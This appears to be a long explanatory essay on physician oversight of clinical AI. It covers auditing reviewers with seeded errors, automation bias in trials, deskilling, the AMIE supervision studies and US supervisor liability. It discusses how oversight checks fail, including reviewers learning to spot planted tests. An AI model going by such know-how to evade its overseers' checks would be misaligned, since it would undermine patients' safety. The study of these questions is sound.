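Time logs are the easiest way to look for rubber-stamping. A company may already collect the data to monitor productivity, as Cigna did with its scorecards. Nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short proves that review didn't happen, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read anything. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative. If a physician approves 500 renewals but opens only four medication lists, that is strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

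A company can also compare reviewers if it assigns cases at random. Suppose five physicians each review 2,000 cases, of which 2% contain errors. A physician who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrules nothing will send back about 32 cases, usually between 21 and 43, so a colleague who sends back only two clearly stands out.

Comparing reviewers to detect rubber-stamping requires knowing how often each one refuses to sign. The Cigna spreadsheet listed totals of 121,000, more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 for three directors, but former Cigna doctors said these were all denials, so the totals don't show how often each director refused to sign one. The comparison also fails if every reviewer rubber-stamps, because none will stand out.

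In a blind second review, another physician examines the same cases without seeing the first physician's answers. The 79% catch rate for hospital pharmacists came from a similar recheck. The second physician will miss some errors too, but a method that ecologists use to count fish can partly correct for that. Suppose the first physician finds 30 errors and the second finds 40, with 24 found by both. The first physician found 24 of the second's 40, or 60%. If 60% is also her catch rate for errors in general, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 errors in total, including four that neither physician found.

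This assumes that the two physicians' misses are unrelated. They probably overlap, which would put the true catch rate below 60%. Blind review also takes a lot of time when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, finding 50 errors would mean rereading at least 10,000 cases, or 500 hours at three minutes each.

### Seeded errors

An auditor can avoid that cost by placing known mistakes in the queue. Suppose she seeds 50 errors among a physician's cases and the physician catches 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

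1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

so the margin is plus or minus about 14 percentage points, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Halving the margin would take 200 seeded errors. If one case in 50 is a test and the physician reviews 160 cases a day, the first 50 tests take about 16 working days.

It takes far fewer errors to detect a reviewer who rubber-stamps work. Someone who catches 60% of errors would miss ten in a row only about once in 10,000 times, so ten straight misses are strong evidence that a reviewer isn't reading.

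Seeding can also change the incentives. In the earlier example, reading a chart cost the physician $7.50 and saved her $3.20. If one case in 50 is a test and each miss costs her $500 in pay, reading saves her another 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per case. The total saving is then $11.20, which is more than the $7.50 cost of reading.

Airport security has long used this method. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons, and undercover testers carry banned objects through checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past US screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a failure would be hard to detect from ordinary screening statistics. In medicine, most of the evidence comes from simulations, such as one in which Douglass and colleagues had nurses check drugs alone or in pairs. There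 seems to be little evidence from live review queues.

Seeding may also make reviewers better at finding real errors. Volunteers in a study by Wolfe and colleagues missed 30% of rare targets. In a 2007 follow-up, the researchers reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding the rare ones.

Seeded errors can be dangerous. If the auditor alters a real patient's prescription and the physician approves it, only a software block keeps the patient from getting the wrong drug, and sooner or later a block will fail. Inventing a patient or altering a copy of an old case, with no connection to a pharmacy, is much safer. Tests of crisis response need extra care because a fake suicidal user could occupy a staff member while a real one waits. The company would need an additional person on duty during the test.

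Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests, because invented patients tend to have short, tidy records and colleagues will warn each other about them. The measured catch rate would then rise without any improvement on real cases. Altered copies of real cases are harder to identify, and the auditor can check whether reviewers recognize them by asking afterwards which cases they think were tests. If their guesses are no better than chance, they can't save effort by reading only the cases they suspect are tests.

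The catch rate for seeded errors also depends heavily on which errors the auditor chooses, as it did in the simulation with chemotherapy nurses. Mistakes the AI has made are probably the best choice, though they leave out any fault that nobody has discovered yet.

Reviewers who expect tests might become too suspicious and reject sound prescriptions, which can also harm patients. A physician who rejected everything would catch every seeded error, so the auditor also has to report how many sound decisions the physician rejected. The auditor should be independent of the company, which could otherwise get an excellent score by planting obvious errors such as tenfold overdoses.

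## Automation bias when clinicians review AI output

A physician who opens every file can still let an AI system's mistakes through. Researchers call it an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to prescribe lisinopril to a patient who shouldn't take it, and an error of omission when she misses a problem that the system also missed, such as the patient's failing kidneys.

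One cause of these errors is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. A physician who reads "probable migraine" at the top of a note is likely to look for signs of migraine. Another cause is reduced search. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a study of colonoscopy videos in which viewers moved their eyes less when software marked possible polyps. This saves effort but may make viewers less likely to see a polyp that the software misses.

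Trust also builds over long runs of correct output. A physician who has checked 200 good drafts has sound evidence that the next one will be good too, so checking it seems unnecessary and usually is. People are especially likely to skip verification when they have a lot on their minds, according to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they also defer more to output that is hard to verify.

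### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the classic experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

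The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not with reading alone, so some of that drop is the loss of good help. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, slightly more than half of the very experienced readers' ratings were also wrong, even though these readers read mammograms for a living.

Newer trials use language models. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

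The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. Their top diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group with flawed advice diagnosed about 62% of the altered ones correctly. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never looked at the flawed advice.

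A physician who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they couldn't.

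So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, but with so few physicians the study could easily have missed a real effect. Overall, the assistant helped. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations, and the physicians working without it couldn't look anything up.)

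The harm from automation bias can also be small. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in only 120. Assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones and 32 right ones into wrong ones. Only 12 of those 32 met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Pathologists can check the AI's suggestion directly against the tissue.

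Messages to patients seem to be a harder case. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and only one physician dealt with all four errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots were warier, making little use of AI drafts and nearly always editing them before sending. But a physician can edit a draft for length and tone without checking its facts, and so leave a wrong dose in it.

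### A catch rate, and what citations do to it

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to calculate a catch rate, which most studies of supervision do not. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the guideline or textbook passages it had relied on. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

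The published counts show how the physicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | AI right (644 answers) | AI wrong (92 answers) | All 736 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

The AI improved the physicians' overall accuracy by 12 percentage points, but it made them worse at the supervisor's job of correcting errors. Of the questions the AI got wrong, they answered 52% correctly before seeing its answer and only 34% afterwards, a drop of about a third.

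The citations seem to account for much of the difference. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so the wrong answers that convinced physicians may simply be ones for which convincing passages exist. The physicians might also have changed some answers on a second look even without the AI. Still, the usual argument for citations is that they let people check the AI's work, and these physicians may have taken them as a sign that it needed no further checking.

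### Whether AI wears away the reviewer's skill

A reviewer needs her own skill to disagree with the machine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced colonoscopists in Poland became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after their clinics introduced AI. According to Zhou's summary of the study, in late 2021 four centers started using software that highlights possible polyps, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

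The doctors were still using AI on other patients at the time, so the study did not measure what happens after AI is gone. They may have lost some skill, or they may have got used to the highlighting and searched less carefully on the days without it.

The study was also observational. Zhou points out that it doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects how much they find, and that the patients before and after differed. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. This difference makes the result more worrying because it should have raised the detection rate. On the other hand, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

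In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after AI is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
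| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain in the last phase almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. Some of these doctors also did very few colonoscopies in that phase, so the result for them is less certain.

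Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once clinicians stop using the AI, which would reconcile the two studies. Even a temporary loss would still be a problem for oversight, however, because reviewers of AI output work with the AI every day.

Doctors who learn with AI from the start might benefit from it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted training improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

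All of these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, so the studies don't cover the more extreme case of a physician who spends her whole week approving an AI system's prescriptions and never treats a patient. The studies also measure how well people spot things on a screen. Deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner is a different skill, and it might fade faster or slower.

### Physicians editing g-AMIE's work

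Google's g-AMIE interviews patients and leaves the diagnosis and plan for a physician to approve. Vedadi and colleagues had independent physicians rate each case note before and after the supervising physician edited it, which makes their study a good test of what a supervisor adds.

The comparison groups were 20 physicians with about five years' experience or less, and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants (PAs). Half of the 60 scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects PAs to handle independently. The 20 supervisors had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know whether a person or the AI had done the interview. They worked in a "clinician cockpit", a screen that ten physicians helped design.

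| Who did the interview | Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | Edits improved the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 93% | 4 of 60 cases | 82% |
| NPs and PAs | 93% | 10 of 60 cases | 63% |
| Early-career physicians | 80% | 12 of 60 cases | 53% |

The supervisors' edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, about three times as many as they improved. Their edits generally helped when they supervised people.

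The supervisors did make some useful changes. They consistently corrected details that the AI had made up or recorded incorrectly. Such errors appeared in its notes about as often as in the clinicians' notes, and they could harm patients. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Supervisors also improved the follow-up plans, though they tended to make the choice of tests worse. The independent raters thought that supervisors hadn't appropriately edited 43% of the messages to g-AMIE's patients.

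Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. They hadn't trained the supervisors for this task. g-AMIE's notes were long, and supervisors often shortened them by cutting the reasoning behind the diagnosis, which a rater might count as a loss. Supervisors and raters may also have disagreed about what counted as good care. Finally, almost any change to an already excellent draft is likely to make it worse. This last explanation is probably the most important, and it will apply even more strongly to better AI systems.

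Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than doing the whole consultation by text had taken in an earlier study, but they still found it tiring. They also wanted more ways to act, such as asking the patient a question directly.

The safeguard at the interview stage worked fairly well. Raters judged that g-AMIE avoided individualized medical advice in 90% of interviews, about as often as the NPs and PAs (92%) and more often than the physicians (72%). None of g-AMIE's lapses was clear-cut, but in roughly one interview in ten, a patient may have received some advice that no supervisor had approved.

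The clinicians were used to giving patients advice and had no practice at withholding it, so the study is weak evidence of how they would perform in a clinic.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE on real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic had a text conversation with it before their visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses itself, presenting them as topics to raise with their clinician.

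A physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing. She had to stop a conversation if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the AI, or asked to stop, or if she saw a potential for clinical harm. After each conversation, she talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up about the content three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

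This is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations truly needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the patients knew that a physician was watching. The study had no comparison group. It also planted no problems, so it did not test how many the supervisors would have caught.

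AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to attend their appointment, and ranked it first for 56%. Blinded physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the clinicians'. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, probably in part because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record.

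Halfway through the study, the team switched to a smaller, faster AI model because the original was responding too slowly. They expected little loss of quality, but the change means that only about 50 of the 100 conversations were with each model. The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards had AMIE's transcript and summary, but in 16 of 60 surveys they reported not having had a chance to review them before the appointment.

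Assigning one physician to each conversation is the closest supervision in any of these studies. It suits a first test on real patients, but like Colorado's rule for therapy chatbots, it would save no professional time if made permanent.

### When the AI is more accurate than its supervisor

Trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions mostly haven't found that a person and an AI system together do better than the AI alone. The usual case for oversight assumes that they will.

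In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only slightly higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (76% compared with 74%). Yet GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

Later trials found that AI helped physicians more, but that physicians using it had no clear advantage over the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two of them. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 did better than those without it but took longer, and they didn't outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who consulted AI at the start and those who got its opinion later both did better than those using conventional resources,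 but neither group did clearly better than the AI alone.

The skin disease study shows how this happens. The AI was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians who had seen its answers were right 82.6% of the time. They rescued 31 of its wrong answers but gave wrong answers to 67 questions that it had got right. In general, a reviewer improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its sound decisions that she spoils. For these physicians, the left side was 4.2% and the right side was 9.1%.

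The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer corrects half of those errors, she can wrongly change only about 1% of its correct decisions before her review lowers overall accuracy. The skin disease study also used Llama 4, which was far from the best model available. With the same method, GPT-5, which is itself no longer new, correctly answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions.

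Supervisors can be useful even when they lower a system's accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A reviewer who delays nine sound prescriptions by a day and stops one that would have put the patient in the hospital has made the system less accurate but done a great deal of good. If she doubts the AI's answer, she can also order a blood test or phone the patient, whereas the physicians in a multiple-choice test had to replace the answer with their own.

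Written cases also favor the AI because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the supervisor may know things the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks or what the hospital changed last week. A supervisor who disagrees with the AI because of extra information is much more likely to be right than one who disagrees after reading the same text. A reviewer who sees only what the AI collected, as may be the case in Utah's prescription pilot, has little of this advantage.

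*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, and the most demanding is synergy, where the person and AI together do better than either alone. These trials suggest that synergy is rare so far. Handover remains useful however accurate the AI is, because a patient with chest pain still needs someone to examine him.

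### Reviewing selected cases only

If reviewing everything wastes physicians' attention and spoils good decisions, the obvious alternative is to send them only the cases where they're likely to help. Mammography is the best precedent. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software estimated each woman's risk from her scan. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, instead of two reading every scan. This cut the amount of reading by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. Because a radiologist still looked at every scan, the trial supports reviewing high-risk cases more heavily but doesn't support leaving the others unreviewed.

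The skin disease study suggests how much reviewing only selected cases could achieve. Three physicians judged the citations for 192 of the questions, and for 38 of these, at least two thought that no passage supported the AI's answer. Those 38 questions included 13 of the AI's 24 errors. A clinic that reviewed only this fifth of the cases would see more than half of the errors, and about one in three of the cases it reviewed would contain one. That should help reviewers stay alert, since people are much better at finding errors that occur often. Physicians also resisted wrong answers best in these cases.

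The other 11 errors would go through unchecked, among 154 cases that looked well supported. That 7% error rate is far too high for prescriptions. Someone also has to judge the citations first, which took three physicians in this study.

Clinicians would have fewer cases to review if the AI referred only those in which its confidence was low. This works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation but had no association with whether its diagnosis was correct. A clinic that used AMIE's confidence to select cases for review would therefore catch roughly as many errors as if it selected them at random.

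Selecting cases for review by fixed rules is safer where the risks are known. A clinic could send every blood thinner renewal to a physician, along with every patient whose last kidney test is more than six months old. It would still need to review a random sample of the remaining cases to find out what the rules were missing.

Selective review makes sense once there is good evidence that the AI rarely makes serious errors in the cases that nobody will review. To collect that evidence, people must first review every case for a while.

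### What might reduce the bias

A physician who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on it, and any disagreement becomes visible. Independent double checks work on the same principle. But she may still abandon a correct answer once she sees that the AI disagrees. Physicians in the skin disease study wrote down their answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones when the AI disagreed.

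A clinic could get more out of this method by sending every disagreement to another physician instead of letting the first one change her mind. In the skin disease study, the physicians' first answers were right for 48 of the AI's 92 errors, so this rule would have flagged at least those 48. It would also have flagged 171 cases in which the AI was right and the physician was wrong. The method takes a lot of physician time, however, since the first physician does most of the work as if there were no AI. It is probably best for a sample of cases, or for the most dangerous drugs.

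The physician should also wait to tell the AI her answer until it has given its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell an AI can move its advice toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. If she types in her suspicion first, the AI's agreement isn't an independent second opinion, because her input may have influenced it.

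Most of the evidence suggests that showing reviewers the AI's reasons doesn't help them catch more errors. *AI Consilium* reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI, the clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of that gain, and showing the AI's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

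A confidence score could help more, because it would show reviewers where to look. But it has to be accurate, and AMIE's confidence wasn't. A wrong answer marked "95% confident" would be worse than one with no score. Chanda and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, more specific warnings, such as a notice that the search found little evidence or that a passage matches the topic but doesn't prove the answer.

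Twenty hours of AI training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. All of them had the training, though, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. General warnings that AI makes mistakes probably do little, since clinicians already know this. Practice with an AI system's actual errors, with feedback on which ones the physician missed, seems more promising. This would resemble the way an auditor might test reviewers with seeded errors, but no trial seems to have shown that it works for clinicians who review AI output.

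In the New England Journal of Medicine in August 2025, Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a way for senior physicians to supervise trainees who use AI. They worry that trainees may lose skills, never develop them, or learn the AI's mistakes as if they were knowledge. When a trainee has used AI on a case, the supervisor asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and the evidence for it, and how the trainee used the AI and checked its answer. The supervisor then gives feedback and advises the trainee on when to rely on AI and when to work without it.

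The approach is sensible and takes only a few minutes per case. It draws on established teaching methods, but the article proposes it without testing it. Teachers are beginning to try related ideas. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnostic task using a chatbot.

Abdulnour's method also depends on a supervisor who learned medicine without AI and can tell when the trainee's reasoning is weak. In 20 years, most supervisors will have trained with AI. Hospitals could preserve the skill of judging reasoning by having physicians handle some cases without AI throughout their careers, as the Norwegian doctors did after their AI was gone. Patients in those cases might get slightly worse care when the AI is better than the physician, so it would be better to use simulated or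 old cases for most of this practice.

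## Who is liable for a supervisee's mistake

When a physician approves a harmful AI recommendation, the patient may sue her, the clinic, the company that built the system, or all three.

Suppose an AI system in Utah renews a man's lisinopril for 90 days. A hospital blood test two weeks earlier showed that his kidneys were failing, but he doesn't mention it and the AI never sees the result. His potassium rises, his heart stops, and he survives with brain damage. Under US law, whoever was supervising the AI could be held liable on several grounds. State courts developed most of these for human supervisees, and the rules differ between states. A patient can usually argue more than one in the same lawsuit.

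### Employers

Under vicarious liability, one party pays for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if it was not at fault. Paterick (2024), in *What Is the Medical and Legal Risk of Physicians Supervising Advanced Practice*, lists three elements for a physician who supervises an NP or PA. The supervisee must have committed the wrongful act, the act must have been within the scope of her employment, and the physician must have been able to control it. Careful hiring and training are no defense, because the law treats such mistakes as a cost of doing business.

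In *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), a patient was severely burned when a surgeon's electric instrument ignited sheets soaked in antiseptic. New York hospitals had been exempt from paying for their nurses' medical mistakes. The state's highest court ended the exemption and made hospitals liable for their employees, like any other business.

An employer generally isn't liable for the mistakes of independent contractors. Many hospital physicians are contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for their mistakes if it led the patient to think they were its staff. If a hospital employs both a physician and the physician assistant she supervises, the hospital is the assistant's employer and the physician is a colleague, though Paterick writes as if every supervising physician were liable for her supervisees' mistakes.

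Texas gives supervisors more protection. Under Section 157.060 of its Occupations Code, a physician isn't liable for a physician assistant (PA)'s prescription solely because she signed the agreement that authorized it, unless she had reason to believe the PA was incompetent.

### Borrowed servants and captains of ships

When one employer lends a worker to another, the borrowed-servant doctrine holds that the borrower is liable for the worker's mistake if it had the right to control how the worker did the task. Some courts extended this into the captain-of-the-ship doctrine, which treats a surgeon as in charge of everyone in the operating room.

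The phrase "captain of the ship" became famous through *McConnell v. Williams*, a 1949 Pennsylvania case. An obstetrician had a hospital intern put silver nitrate into a newborn's eyes, and the baby lost the sight of one eye. The state's supreme court let a jury decide whether the intern was working as the obstetrician's servant at that moment. Charitable hospitals in Pennsylvania were then immune from such lawsuits, so the physician was often the only defendant who could pay damages.

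That immunity has mostly disappeared, and some courts have dropped the doctrine. The Texas Supreme Court rejected it in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case in which nurses had miscounted the sponges during an operation. The court held that a surgeon is liable for the mistakes of a hospital's nurses only if he had the right to control them in that task. Control can be hard to establish even when the supervisee is a person. In *Traster v. Steinreich* (1987), an Ohio appeals court found that reasonable people could disagree about how much control a surgeon had over a resident on the evening in question.

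### Supervisors who never saw the patient

A claim of negligent supervision rests on the supervisor's own fault. The patient must show that the supervisor owed him a duty, failed to supervise with reasonable care, and caused his injury by that failure.

Physicians may owe a duty of care to someone they never examined, although they often assume otherwise. Lori Meyerhoffer, a physician and lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Never even saw the patient?*, warns that this assumption is often wrong, and two state supreme courts have agreed with her.

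One evening in 1984, Richard Kazior was on call to supervise obstetrics residents in North Carolina. He stayed at home, about two miles from the hospital, and kept his telephone line open, according to the appeals court opinion on Justia. The residents delivered a baby who suffered severe injuries. Kazior worked for neither the hospital nor the medical school, but his practice had contracted to supervise the residents. In 1992 the state's supreme court let the family's claim against him proceed. A dissent, reproduced in Cetient's *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital, Inc*, argued that the residents were the hospital's agents and that nothing showed Kazior had been negligent in any responsibility he had taken on.

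The Ohio case began in 1995 at Akron City Hospital. The supervising obstetrician, Dr. Stover, argued that he owed the patient no duty because he had no contact with her and took no part in her care. According to Midpage's *Lownsbury v. VanBuren*, the family replied that he had assumed the duty by contracting to supervise. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court accepted that such a contract can create a duty even without direct or indirect contact with the patient. But whether he breached that duty depends on what he agreed to do, according to Horty Springer's *Lownsbury v. VanBuren*, a law firm's summary. A supervisor may therefore reduce her liability by promising less supervision.

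In another Ohio case from 2002, an attending saw an emergency patient for four minutes, discussed him with the resident, reviewed the chart and signed off. Both physicians missed a ruptured appendix. The court found the attending personally immune because he had acted only as a supervisor, according to Horty Springer's *Kaiser v. Ohio State Univ*. Ohio gives state employees this protection, but patients can sue the state instead. The attending could have lost his immunity if he had treated the patient independently of his supervisory role.

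Causation may be the hardest element for patients of AI systems to prove. A patient normally has to show that proper supervision would *more likely than not* have prevented the injury. Suppose careful reviewers catch 40% of a type of AI error, and a physician approves 100 such errors unread, each of which injures a different patient. Careful review would have prevented about 40 of the injuries, but no patient can show that his injury was probably one of them. If careful reviewers catch 60%, all 100 patients might win. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding injury, but in the others a reviewer's liability could depend on a catch rate that almost nobody has measured.

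### Therapists and *Tarasoff*

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they released him when he seemed rational. Harvey Powelson, the psychiatrist who headed the department, then directed staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

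Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued the psychologist who had treated her killer, the psychologist's superior, Harvey Powelson, and others. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court let the claims against the therapists, including Powelson, proceed, but it didn't set a separate rule for supervisors. The university settled before those claims went to trial. Many states have since adopted some version of the duty, and California has narrowed its own to serious threats against identifiable victims.

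The words "should have determined" could matter a great deal for therapy chatbots. A supervisor who relies on an associate's account can say she never heard about the threat, but a chatbot's supervisor may have it in a log she didn't read. A court would then have to decide whether she should have. Damages for a death would exceed the penalties in Utah's chatbot law, which Epstein Becker Green puts at up to $2,500 per violation.

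### Losing a license

A licensing board can discipline a supervisor even if no patient is injured and no one sues. Paterick describes a PA who opened her own clinic and later began offering Botox. Her off-site supervising physician had never given Botox. The two skipped the monthly meetings required in their first six months and could document only one quality meeting in 13 months. An anonymous complaint led to an investigation.

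Discipline may frighten supervisors more than lawsuits do, because malpractice insurance pays damages but can't restore a lost license. Extreme cases can also become criminal matters. LSU's *Supervising Medical Students and Residents* lists criminal investigation among the risks of improper delegation and cites Libby Zion, a young woman who died after questionable care from residents in a New York hospital.

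### Whether liability makes supervisors careful

There is little direct evidence on whether liability improves supervision, and the evidence about physicians in general is discouraging. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice pressure and the quality of care, and most found no association. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers couldn't sue over their treatment. Hospital spending on these soldiers was about 5% lower than on patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

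One reason is that few patients sue. Studdert and colleagues (2000) found that about 97% of patients injured by negligence in Utah and Colorado hospitals did not sue. The earlier estimate that a physician saves $3.20 by reading a chart assumed that one missed error in 100 leads to a lawsuit against her. If one missed error in ten injures a patient and 3% of those patients sue, three in 1,000 lead to a lawsuit, and her saving falls to 96 cents. Insurance reduces the saving further.

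Brock and colleagues (2017) found that in the decade to 2014, there were about 11 to 19 malpractice payments a year per 1,000 physicians, compared with 1 to 2.5 per 1,000 PAs or NPs. These rates aren't directly comparable, because physicians do riskier work and patients may also sue the physician or employer over an NP's mistake. McMichael and colleagues (2018) found that payments on behalf of physicians fell by as much as 31% when states loosened their rules for NPs, which suggests that supervision exposes physicians to real liability. Yet many of the nurses in Martin and Alexander's survey had no physician reviewing their records, so this liability evidently doesn't lead every supervisor to review them.

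Anesthesia is the best counterexample. Anesthesiologists in the 1980s faced very high malpractice premiums, so they studied old claims and adopted monitoring standards, such as continuous measurement of blood oxygen. Deaths and premiums fell, though technology was improving anyway. Liability seems to have helped because a whole profession could examine its mistakes together and change its equipment. An AI developer is in a good position to do the same, unlike a physician who gets one claim in ten years.

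Liability could make reviewers of AI less independent. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but only 50% did when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the AI whenever it flags something, and faces less legal risk in missing a problem that the AI also misses.

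### Software can't be negligent

Vicarious liability passes a wrongdoer's liability on to someone else. This is hard to apply to AI, because software owes nobody a duty and a patient can't sue it. If nobody reviewed the man's lisinopril renewal, there may be no negligent employee whose liability a court could pass on to the company.

The borrowed-servant doctrine at least provides a useful test, which is who controlled the details of the work. When a hospital rents an AI system, that control is usually divided. The developer controls the model, and the hospital controls which patients and records it gets. The captain-of-the-ship doctrine fits badly because it is based on a surgeon being in the same room.

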